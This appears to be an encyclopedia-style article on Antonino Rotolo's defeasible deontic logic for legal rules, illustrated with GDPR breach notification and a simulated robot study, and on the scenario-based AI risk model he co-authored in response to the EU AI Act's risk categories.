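# Antonino Rotolo's scenario-based risk assessment model for the EU AI Act

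## Rotolo's logic of legal rules before the AI Act

Antonino Rotolo is a philosopher of law and logician at the University of Bologna. With Claudio Novelli, the first author, and Federico Casolari, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, he has proposed a way of assessing risk under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI. The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories largely by their field of use, and these categories determine which duties apply. Rotolo and his co-authors propose that regulators also assess the dangers of the concrete scenario in which a system is used, the people and values affected, and the safeguards in place. Later versions of the model express this assessment in formal rules. The logic behind those rules is older than the Act, and Rotolo worked on it for about two decades, mostly with the computer scientist Guido Governatori.

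Rotolo took a degree in philosophy at Bologna in 1995 and a doctorate in philosophy of law at Padua in 2000, after a year with the logic group in the computer science department of King's College London. According to his curriculum vitae on the University of Bologna's website, he became a full professor in 2014, served as vice rector for research from 2015 to 2021, and has headed Alma AI, the university's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence, since 2026. His chair is in philosophy of law, though people often class his work as legal informatics. Much of it concerns an old question in legal theory, which is what follows from a body of norms when some have exceptions and people break others.

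### Exceptions and broken duties in classical logic

Both problems appear in Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. A controller, the organisation responsible for the data, must notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of it. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must explain the delay, as *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) sets out. No notice is required if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms, an exception quoted in *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025). Controllers must still document every breach, even one they need not report, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes.

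Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard form adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that", to classical logic, which is monotonic: a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Legal exceptions, however, often remove conclusions. Suppose a lawyer writes Article 33 of the GDPR as two classical conditionals. The first says that if there is a breach, there is a duty to notify, and the second says that if the breach carries no likely risk, there is no such duty. The theft of a well-encrypted laptop satisfies both conditions, so the conclusions contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The lawyer can avoid this by limiting the first conditional to breaches that do carry a risk. But then nobody can derive a duty to notify without first proving that the exception does not apply, and each new exception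 means rewriting the rule.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone breaks another duty, cause a different problem. The duty to explain a late notice is one example. Suppose that (1) the controller ought to notify in time; (2) it ought to be the case that, if the controller notifies in time, it sends no explanation for lateness; (3) if it does not notify in time, it ought to send one; and (4) it did not notify in time. These statements seem consistent, but in standard deontic logic the first two yield an obligation not to send an explanation, the last two yield an obligation to send one, and an axiom rules out having both obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same problem in many related systems. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) reports that a GDPR duty and its fallback,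 entered into a theorem prover with a little background, were inconsistent under standard deontic logic.

### Facts, rules and priorities

Governatori, Rotolo and others built Defeasible Deontic Logic on earlier work in defeasible reasoning. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a priority relation between rules. A strict rule, written with the arrow →, yields its conclusion whenever its conditions hold, which suits definitions. A defeasible rule, written with the arrow ⇒, yields its conclusion when its conditions hold unless a stronger applicable rule supports the opposite conclusion. A small O or P on the arrow marks the conclusion as an obligation or a permission.

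Leaving aside the fallback duty for now, one could write Article 33 as follows. The encoding is a simplified illustration and does not come from Governatori and Rotolo's papers.

- d: security_failure, data_lost → breach
- r1: breach ⇒O notify_72h
- r2: breach, risk_unlikely ⇒P ¬notify_72h
- r3: breach ⇒O document
- priority: r2 > r1

The logic derives an obligation if at least one rule for it is applicable, meaning that all the rule's conditions hold, and every rule that requires or permits the opposite fails. An opposing rule fails if one of its conditions does not hold or if an applicable rule for the obligation has priority over it. If two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, the logic derives neither conclusion.

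A condition fails when it cannot be derived from the theory. Therefore, r1 applies when the theory contains no information about the risk, and the controller's critics do not have to prove that risk_unlikely is false. Adding the fact risk_unlikely makes r2 applicable. Because r2 outranks r1, a permission not to notify then replaces the duty to notify. The theory never yields both conclusions at once, so there is no contradiction. The duty to document remains, because r2 concerns only notification.

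The exception takes the form of a permission because a permission expressly granted by a norm can limit an existing duty. Legal theorists call this strong permission, as distinct from weak permission, which is merely the absence of a prohibition and cannot limit a duty. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), by Rotolo, Governatori, Francesco Olivieri and Simone Scannapieco, examines how to derive both kinds.

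### The operator ⊗

If a controller has stayed silent for 72 hours, the silence could be an exception to the duty or a violation of it. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre (2013) formalized the principle that such a case counts as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the first, which gives offenders few chances to pass off an offence as a special case. Priorities determine which obligation overrides the other, but not what the offender must do after a violation.

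In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception that leaves the primary duty in force but gives the addressee a second, worse way to comply with the norm. The operator ⊗ combines both obligations in a single norm. "a ⊗ b" makes a obligatory and, if a is violated, makes b obligatory as compensation. In a longer chain such as a ⊗ b ⊗ c, c compensates for failing to do b. The expression "a ⊗ b" resembles "a or b", except that order matters. Someone who does b after violating a has satisfied the norm, but less well than someone who did a.

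Legislators rarely put a duty and its compensation in a single norm, so Governatori and Rotolo provide a rule for combining separate norms. If one norm makes *a* obligatory under some conditions, and another makes *b* obligatory under further conditions when *a* is violated, one may derive a norm that makes *a* ⊗ *b* obligatory under all the conditions together. Any original norm that the combined norm covers is redundant and can be removed. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal with respect to a norm if it contains no violation, sub-ideal if it contains a violation that has been compensated, and non-ideal if neither the duty nor any of its compensations has been met. If a person violates *a* and then does *b*, the situation is non-ideal under the two separate norms, because the first provides no compensation. Under the combined norm it is sub-ideal, which is surely what the legislator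 meant.

The 2006 system has limits that its creators acknowledge. It leaves the denial of a ⊗ b undefined, because they could not settle what it would mean, and it lacks ordinary "and" and "or". In their example, a child eats the cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him that he must buy another or apologise. The system can represent such alternatives only indirectly, by letting each compensate for the other. Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proved that a substantial fragment of the logic translates into classical modal logic, the general logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "obligatorily". Within that fragment, ⊗ looks more like a convenient notation than a gain in expressive power, though it does help someone encoding a statute by keeping a duty and its remedy together.

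With the operator available, r1 can carry its fallback:

- r1: breach ⇒O notify_72h ⊗ notify_late_with_reasons

Suppose a day has passed since a retailer discovered that someone had copied its customer file. The only relevant fact is breach. Rule r1 applies and r2 does not, so the retailer must give notice within the 72 hours and record the breach. If it gives notice at hour 50, it satisfies the first element of the chain, and the second never takes effect.

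Suppose the 72 hours have passed without a notice. The facts are then breach and ¬notify_72h. Nothing has defeated r1, so the duty to notify in time stands, and the retailer has violated it. The violation activates the second element, which requires a late notice with reasons. The retailer also still owes the record.

In the last situation the retailer also stayed silent for 72 hours, but the stolen file was unreadable and the facts include risk_unlikely. Rule r2 applies and outranks r1, so the first element of the chain is no longer obligatory. The silence is therefore not a violation, and the second element, which would compensate for one, does not apply. The retailer owes only the record. It acted the same way in the second situation, and its obligations differ only because of the risk_unlikely fact.

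This encoding is open to challenge on one point, because Article 33 sets the 72-hour limit "where feasible". A lawyer could argue that a controller who could not have reported sooner has violated nothing. On that reading, infeasibility should be a further exception alongside r2, with a separate duty to give reasons. The logic can represent either reading, so whoever writes the rules has to choose one.

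### Checking a business process

An organisation would rather learn that its breach procedure is unlawful before using it. Governatori and Rotolo extended the logic to this task in *A conceptually rich model of business process compliance* and a companion paper, *Norm Compliance in Business Process Modeling* (2010). A process model lays out tasks, their order and the points where the path can branch. To check one, an analyst first normalises the norms, combining duties with their compensations as above. Each task carries a note of what becomes true once somebody has performed it. The checker follows the possible paths, works out from the accumulated facts which obligations are in force, and compares them with what the path delivers. Applied to the retailer, this gives:

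| Path through the breach procedure | Result under the Article 33 rules |
|---|---|
| Notice at hour 50; breach recorded | Full compliance |
| Legal review holds the notice until hour 90; notice gives reasons; breach recorded | Compensated violation |
| Legal review holds the notice until hour 90; notice gives no reasons; breach recorded | Non-compliance |
| Assessor finds risk unlikely; no notice; breach recorded | Full compliance |

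The last row depends on combining the two parts of the logic. Under the 2006 definitions alone, the path would be non-ideal, because r1's condition holds and neither of its elements has come about. The combined logic first checks whether the obligation still holds once r2 is applied. It doesn't, so r1 does not make the path non-ideal.

The middle category is useful in practice because a manager who sees only "compliant" or "non-compliant" cannot tell a procedure that meets its deadline from one that routinely misses it and then issues an apology. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) describes Regorous, software for such compliance checks, which implements a method by Governatori and Shazia Sadiq. Work that applied ⊗ to rights, and compliance checking to the AI Act, came a decade later.

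Programs that share legal rules need a common file format as well as a logic. LegalRuleML is an XML language for legal norms, and the standards body OASIS published version 1.0 in 2021. It has markup for obligations and permissions, the strength of a rule, the rules that override others, and ordered lists of duties and remedies. A theory like the one above can therefore move between systems with each rule linked to its source text. Waldner and colleagues list six people for the specification, including Governatori but not Rotolo. Rotolo's role is easier to trace in the research around the standard, and includes co-editing the proceedings of the 2010 conference of RuleML, the wider rule-language community, and chairing or co-chairing its conference. Rotolo also belonged to the Bologna team in ESTRELLA (2006–2008), a European project on standard representations of legal knowledge, and coordinated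 Bologna's share of MIREL (2016–2019), a project on mining and reasoning with legal texts.

### Agents with duties and plans

The person required to file the notice may intend to do something else. Governatori and Rotolo (2007), in *BIO Logical Agents*, model this conflict by giving a software agent separate rules for beliefs, intentions and obligations (hence BIO). They follow an earlier architecture, BOID, which also includes desires. All three types of rule are defeasible, so what an agent does when its plan conflicts with its duty depends on which type has priority.

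An agent that handles breach reports for a listed company might have three rules. One produces the belief that a breach has occurred, another produces the intention to withhold bad news until after the quarterly results, a week away, and a third, r1, produces the obligation to notify within 72 hours. In a social agent the obligation defeats the intention, so the agent drops its plan to wait, while in a selfish or "deviant" agent the intention defeats the obligation. In both types, an intention never outweighs a conflicting belief, so the agent cannot plan as if the breach had not happened. Fixing the agent's type in advance is a coarse way to settle these conflicts. *Norm Compliance of Rule-Based Cognitive Agents* (Rotolo, 2011) explored a more selective method, which uses belief revision techniques to change the agent's rules so that it reconsiders the particular intentions that prevent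 compliance.

These were designs on paper. In 2026, Waldner and colleagues, including Governatori but not Rotolo, implemented a version on a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the cell opposite its start, and the centre cell is off limits. A yellow sign means the arm must first take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has avoided the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre; if not, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. One rule uses ⊗ directly to require that the cube stay out of the centre and, failing that, leave it. The arm's only inputs are camera images and the position of its own joints. A learned model predicts the outcome of each push, small readout models ("probes") translate the prediction into facts such as "the cube is in cell 4", and the logic returns a verdict before the arm moves.

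The team compared three agents over 400 runs each. The "realistic" agent ignored the law, the "social" agent discarded every push it predicted would be illegal, and the "deviant" agent weighed violations against progress. Unlike in the original BIO framework, their social agent also ranks obligations above beliefs. The social agent kept the cube legal in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent, and reached the goal in 66.2%. The deviant agent reached the goal in 95.8% of runs and kept out of the centre in 44.8%. The social agent moved into the centre on 53.5% of the occasions it could have when the sign permitted it, against 7.4% when the sign forbade it, so the exception had its intended effect. In another test, the team added a rule partway through each run and reset the sign, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in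 152 runs, and in 112 of these it had been permitted there until the reset. The fallback duty got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

Perception errors caused most of the failures. A control agent with the same rules and perfect knowledge of the cube's position complied in 93% of runs. The social agent's duty to leave the centre arose 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push.

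The main comparison is limited evidence because it sets an agent with rules against one without, and a hand-coded instruction to "avoid the centre" might have done as well on that single prohibition. The study does support the narrower claim that exceptions, compensations and mid-course amendments can run inside a working planner, and that an engineer can use the log of rules and facts to trace a failure to the reasoning or to the camera. Nobody has yet tried the system on a physical robot.

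### Terms that resist encoding

The standing objection to all such systems is that legal language has an open texture. "Undue delay", "feasible" and "unlikely to result in a risk" have no fixed boundary, and lawyers argue over the borderline cases. In the Article 33 example, the outcome depended entirely on risk_unlikely, which was entered in the theory as a fact, but someone has to decide whether it is true. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) points out that the controller may have 72 hours or less to make this assessment, with large sums at stake if it errs in either direction.

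The nearest thing to a reply from Rotolo and Governatori is to bring interpretation inside the logic. The long handbook chapter *Logic and the Law* (2021), by Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor, treats legal interpretation as one more field for defeasible and deontic reasoning, alongside legal hierarchies and changes in the law. On this approach a reading of a term is a conclusion that arguments support and other arguments can defeat. For Article 33 one might add:

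- r4: encrypted ⇒ risk_unlikely
- r5: encrypted, key_stolen ⇒ ¬risk_unlikely
- priority: r5 > r4

Encryption now supports the finding that risk is unlikely, but the theft of the key overturns that finding, so the duty to notify applies again without any change to r1 or r2. This answers part of the objection, because rules can spell out an unsettled term, and courts can refine its meaning case by case without changing the rest of the encoding. But r4 is itself vague about how strong the encryption must be, and even if finer rules are added, someone must eventually make a judgement.

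The robot study suggests that the difficulty also affects rules that look precise, such as "Do not enter the centre cell". When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different readings of "enter", the social agent's compliance ranged from 65.5%, if any part of the cube counted at any moment of its path, to 97.8%, if only the cube's midpoint at rest counted. They propose publishing each rule with the concrete test its drafters had in mind, so that others can audit the engineer's choice. In the Article 33 case, that would mean publishing r4 and r5 along with r2, so that a supervisory authority that thought encryption a poor guide to risk would know which line to dispute.

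## The 2023 case against fixed risk categories

The GDPR leaves controllers to judge whether a breach is likely to put people at risk, but the drafts of the AI Act left organisations far less to judge. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed listing in the legislation itself the uses of AI that belong in each of four risk categories. The European Parliament kept this structure in the version it approved on 14 June 2023.

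The drafts banned uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were allowed under certain conditions. The provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, had to manage the system's risks, check its data, document it and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider also had to complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the legal requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, had to meet transparency requirements so that people knew they were talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, had no new requirements.

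### The argument, premise by premise

A month later, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2023) argued in *Taking AI risks seriously* that these categories would misjudge risk. The five-page opinion column in *AI & Society* reports no test on any real system and does not use Rotolo's logic of defeasible rules. Its contribution note credits the opening argument to Taddeo and Floridi, the risk model to Novelli, and the worked illustration to Casolari and Rotolo, though all five revised the whole text.

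Novelli and colleagues argue that the drafts of the AI Act fix a system's risk category by its field of use, such as education, employment or law enforcement, whatever else is true of the system. They are concerned with legal risk, the detriment that follows when a system violates a legal value such as privacy or equality. Such values often compete, and lawyers usually weigh them case by case, but the drafts treat them as technical standards, which a product either meets or does not.

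They argue that the legislature has therefore fixed the balance between values in advance, and nobody can revise it when circumstances differ. As a result, the category will misstate the magnitude of some risks, meaning the likelihood of detriment and the severity of its consequences. If it overstates a risk, firms bear compliance costs that no proportionality judgement can reduce, and society may miss out on benefits to the values the law protects. If it understates a risk, the rules are too lenient.

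Two employers might use the same software to rank job applicants. One rejects thousands of people based only on the ranking, while the other interviews all five of its applicants regardless of rank. Both uses fall into the same risk category, which seems wrong if the categories are meant to reflect risk.

The premise about technical standards is too strong, however, because many duties within the all-or-nothing category are flexible. In the Act as adopted, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and accuracy need only be "appropriate". The second employer's supplier could therefore do less than the first's, though it would still have to complete the paperwork. Any rule written in advance will misjudge some cases, so the objection depends on how many the categories misjudge and how badly. The column neither counts these cases nor names a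 misclassified system.

Novelli and colleagues welcomed two changes in Parliament's text of June 2023. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk", judged by its severity, intensity, likelihood, duration and targets. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, would have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. But the text gave no method for either assessment, and both applied only to the high-risk category.

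Rotolo and his co-authors argue that general-purpose AI makes the problem worse because its field of use is unknown when someone has to classify it. A model that can draft emails, tutor children and summarise asylum files has no single intended purpose, so classifying it by field is arbitrary.

### A model from climate science

Their alternative keeps the four categories but applies them to risk scenarios. To estimate the magnitude of each scenario's risk, they adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC explains climate risk by three determinants. Hazard is a potential source of harm, exposure is what the hazard might affect, and vulnerability is whatever makes the exposed people or things susceptible. For a coastal town, these might be a storm surge, the houses near the sea and their weak foundations.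 In 2021 the climate researcher Nicholas Simpson and colleagues added a fourth determinant, response, which covers measures against the risk, such as a sea wall. They also included the drivers behind each determinant and how the drivers interact.

Novelli and colleagues chose this framework because climate risk and AI risk are both hard to predict, arise from many interacting factors and depend heavily on context and on who is affected. The analogy is weakest for exposure. A surveyor can count the houses exposed to a climate risk, but the exposed assets in the AI version are mainly values such as health, justice and equality, which have no common unit.

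Drivers can interact in three ways. In an aggregate interaction their effects add up, in a compounding one they intensify or alter each other, and in a cascading one the first sets off the next. The same patterns can link AI risk as a whole to risks of other types. The column gives examples at each level:

| Level | Aggregate | Compounding | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Biased data, interaction with other devices, coding mistakes | Unrepresentative data and a model fitted too closely to its training examples | An opaque model leads to unpredictability and threats to security |
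| Exposure | Harm to the right to asylum and to asylum seekers' privacy | Harm to the environment and to health | Less access to education, then less equality and democratic legitimacy |
| Vulnerability | A vulnerable setting that also lacks monitoring | Personal disadvantages that intersect | Missing liability rules, which create further vulnerabilities |
| AI risk and other risks | Harm from the system and from bad policy | Weaknesses in the digital infrastructure the system runs on | Damage to innovation, or concentration of power |

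The table has no row for response because the column offers no such examples for it. Response separates intrinsic risk from net risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place. Those safeguards include other laws, so an assessor would count the protection that the GDPR already provides. On this account, the drafts of the AI Act covered the determinants but none of the interactions.

The bottom row of the table covers extrinsic risks, which arise outside the system, in markets, liability rules or infrastructure. The model also includes ancillary risks, which the regulation creates or increases. Banning a system, for example, gives up its benefits, may deter innovation, and may push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. Novelli and colleagues therefore want regulators to justify a ban by its net effect on all the values involved, including those it was not designed to protect.

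Weighing exposed values calls for a three-part proportionality test. Placing a system in a stricter category is suitable only if it helps some value, necessary only if no equally suitable option interferes less with other values, and proportionate in the narrow sense only if the gain to one value justifies the harm to another. The column does not give a formula for this weighing, but the authors' 2024 paper does.

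The test fits awkwardly into the model in two respects. First, it treats a risk category as the measure under review, although the category is supposed to be the model's output. An assessor could propose a category, test it and adjust it, but the column does not describe such a procedure. Second, the weight of exposure depends on both the values a system promotes and those it endangers. A surveillance tool with large benefits for public safety could therefore score low on exposure even though it affected the privacy of millions, and the score would not show why.

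### A dialogue language model

Casolari and Rotolo illustrate their approach with a large language model specialised in dialogue, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Its hazard drivers are the opacity of the model, the size of the dataset, and poor or misused training data, which can compound to produce discrimination. The exposed values include copyright in the training data and people's privacy, which are weighed against values the model may serve, such as public safety. Ethnicity, gender, wealth, age and education are drivers of vulnerability because they affect how badly discrimination or misinformation hurts someone. Response includes data standards, transparency, checks for bias, human oversight, and differential privacy, which adds noise in training to stop attackers extracting personal information.

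The extrinsic risks are legal and economic. Poor rules on who pays for damage could make the model riskier and might even cause the AI market to break down. An ancillary risk is that strict rules on training data could keep new firms out and weaken competition.

The illustration shows, as intended, that an assessor can find most of the drivers in the Act's own provisions. But it assigns no weights and doesn't arrive at a risk category. It also describes a technology more than a scenario. A bookshop that drafts newsletters with the model and a hospital that advises patients with it would differ in the people exposed, their vulnerability and the available safeguards, and such differences were the reason for abandoning fixed categories.

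### Cost and predictability

Novelli and colleagues accept that their proposal could make the Act harder to apply. Classifying systems by broad field of use is crude, but it makes them easier to approve and monitor, and case-by-case assessment might deter investment in the short term. They suggest three remedies. EU legislation could name the key risk drivers for each field already on the high-risk list, which would reduce deployers' work and limit arbitrary decisions by national authorities. Software could automate part of the assessment. Regulators could also phase the method in, starting with a few deployers, perhaps of lower-risk systems, and refining it before requiring it of others. In the long run, they expect better-fitting categories to save more than the assessments cost.

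They give no figures for that forecast. The first remedy is the most practical, though it again starts from fields of use. Automation requires someone to first state the drivers and their interactions precisely, which the later rule-based versions attempt. A phase-in that starts with lower-risk systems would take few resources, but it would reveal little about the hard cases.

None of the remedies fully restores predictability. A provider can look up a field of use before writing any code, but it may not know the scenario until it has a customer. If the risk category changed with each deployment, the provider could not tell in advance which duties to design for.

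### Critics of the adopted Act

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and gives examples that the column lacks. A tool that finds duplicates in a dataset can be listed as high-risk because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for an exemption. A health application that does not qualify as a medical device may escape almost all duties, even if it could harm patients. Ebers, a professor of IT law at Tartu, acknowledges support for the research from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, which have an interest in lighter duties. His examples can still be checked against the Act.

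Ebers also objects that the Act has no general procedure for weighing risks against benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by a larger benefit, but it is unclear whether the AI Act would allow the same defence for a diagnostic system that is opaque but more accurate than its rivals. The categories also had little evidence behind them. The Commission conceded that robust data on AI harms were scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations.

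Ebers argues that risk comes in degrees, whereas conduct either violates a fundamental right or does not. Risk analysis also tends to look at society as a whole, where averaging can hide grave harm to a few people. This argument also counts against Novelli and colleagues, whose model is more open to it than a fixed list is because it offsets damaged values against promoted ones. The best reply is that courts already balance interests when they use proportionality to decide whether a restriction violates a right. But a court hears the person affected, and the method in the column does not involve that person in constructing the scenario.

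In *Risks Without Rights?*, a study of AI in the making of laws and regulations, Rangone and Megale (2025) also worry that the Act's approach leaves rights under-protected. Porto Alegre in Brazil has passed an ordinance written with ChatGPT, and the European Commission uses software to analyse responses to its consultations. If responses are grouped poorly, a minority opinion could look like the majority's. A tool that searches for obsolete rules could lead to the repeal of protections against discrimination. Yet the high-risk list's entry on democratic processes covers only courts, dispute resolution, elections and voting.

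Rangone and Megale oppose the 2023 argument only in part. They too blame categories fixed in advance, and they favour case-by-case assessment, but they want more protection, while Ebers mostly wants less regulation. Because so much political effort went into the Act, they doubt that a new risk method has any chance in the short term, and they recommend guidelines and codes of conduct.

### How far the Act now answers the argument

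The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeping the four risk levels. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. These include untargeted scraping of images for face databases and real-time remote identification by police in public places. Other remote biometric identification is high-risk rather than banned, although the 2023 column implied a complete ban on facial recognition. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party check (Article 6(1) and Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)).

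Article 6(3) makes the list less rigid. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects deviations from past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Software that removes duplicate job applications could therefore be exempt, but software that ranks applicants could not. This brings the Act somewhat closer to assessing risk by scenario, but the exemption depends on the system's task and largely ignores the scale of use, the people affected and the safeguards. It also cannot make an unlisted system high-risk.

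Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to the list or remove them. The criteria for additions include past harm, imbalances of power, the benefits of the system and existing legal protection, which relate to all four determinants. However, the Commission applies these criteria to a whole class of uses. It can also add uses only within areas already on the list, as Rangone and Megale point out, and adding a new area requires new legislation.

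The closest thing in the Act to a risk scenario is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. As adopted in 2024, it binds public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Rangone and Megale describe it more narrowly, as a duty of public bodies. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who might be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The answers do not change the system's category, although Novelli and colleagues wanted such an assessment to do so. The recitals of the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mention no change to Article 7 or Article 27.

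General-purpose models have a separate tier. All providers of these models must document them and summarise their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and hence systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold avoids the need to guess how a model will be used, but it is another fixed proxy for risk. Ebers notes that smaller models can be just as risky, and attributes the figure to lobbying by France and Germany for their own start-ups.

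A system built on such a model can still be high-risk because of its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes such uses. The category of a general assistant would then depend largely on its provider's sales material, and the bookshop with its newsletters could be using a high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding. They were due in February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the draft appeared only in May. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

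Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That is fair for the list of high-risk uses, but one new prohibition works much as the 2023 column proposed. It covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system is not intended for this but could foreseeably do it, the ban applies only where the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. One image generator can therefore be banned while another with the same capabilities is allowed, because of differences in their safeguards, which count as "response" in the model. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties for regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

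The larger change is to the timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
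| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard appeared in October 2026. As of December 2026, no provider has to meet the requirements that the 2023 column criticised, so there is no enforcement record to show how many systems the categories place at the wrong risk level. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year, and those reviews could begin to provide this evidence once the duties apply.

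## The 2024 method for scoring a scenario

The 2023 column told regulators to weigh the drivers of risk in each scenario but gave no scores for doing so. The same five authors supplied scores in *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Digital Society* in March 2024. Their method has two stages. An assessor first estimates how likely and how severe the harm in a scenario is, and uses a grid to find the risk category. The assessor then checks whether the restrictions for that category are proportionate to the values at stake. The paper follows drafts of the AI Act up to January 2024, which explains several mismatches with the adopted text.

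### From a scenario to a category

The worked example is software used during a criminal trial to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its hazards include an opaque model, outdated or incomplete training data, and doubtful validity, meaning it may not measure what it is supposed to. Together, these can lead the software to overestimate reoffending in certain groups. If the court can see how the software reaches its predictions, someone may notice and correct the bad data, which would stop the hazards from compounding.

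The exposed values include equality, the right to a defence and criminal culpability (the principle that the state should punish people only for their own guilt). The assessor must weigh these against values the software is meant to serve, such as safety, legal certainty and efficient trials. Poverty, ethnicity and lack of education can make defendants more vulnerable, and so can judges and lawyers who do not understand the software's limits. The response includes data standards, bias checks, human oversight and rules against inputs such as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic or social background.

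Hazard and response together determine the likelihood of harm. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine its severity. The two estimates meet in this matrix:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
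| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Suppose the reoffending software has a 0.70 likelihood of causing serious harm (the paper gives no such figures). The matrix puts the system in the unacceptable category, so the law would ban it. If the developer lowers the likelihood to 0.50 by removing postal codes and adding bias checks, the system becomes high-risk and courts may use it under conditions. If human oversight then lowers the likelihood to 0.15, the risk is minimal and no duties apply.

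That last step is circular, because the Act itself requires human oversight and data standards for high-risk systems. If counting these safeguards moves a system into a lower category, the Act no longer requires them, and a developer who then drops them raises the likelihood again. An assessor could avoid this by counting only safeguards that other laws require, such as the GDPR, but the worked case does not make this distinction.

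The first column of the matrix is also lenient. A serious harm with a likelihood just under 0.20 brings no duties, and a major one brings only transparency requirements. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act puts severity first. For example, it restricts live facial recognition by police because of its effect on rights, no matter how rarely a particular scan causes harm. On their reading, an assessor should establish the severity of the harm before considering its likelihood, and a very low likelihood might reduce a ban to high-risk duties but would not necessarily remove regulation altogether.

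They also point out that a likelihood means little until someone defines the event. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious injustice to any one defendant. Across 1,000 defendants, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such injustice is about 63%. The system would be minimal-risk under the first figure and unacceptable under the second. Novelli and colleagues do not say which to use, nor do they give a rule for turning drivers into a likelihood or a severity. They accept that others might fill in the cells differently, for example by choosing "high" for a moderate harm with a likelihood of 0.20 to 0.40.

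### ALARP and the weight formula

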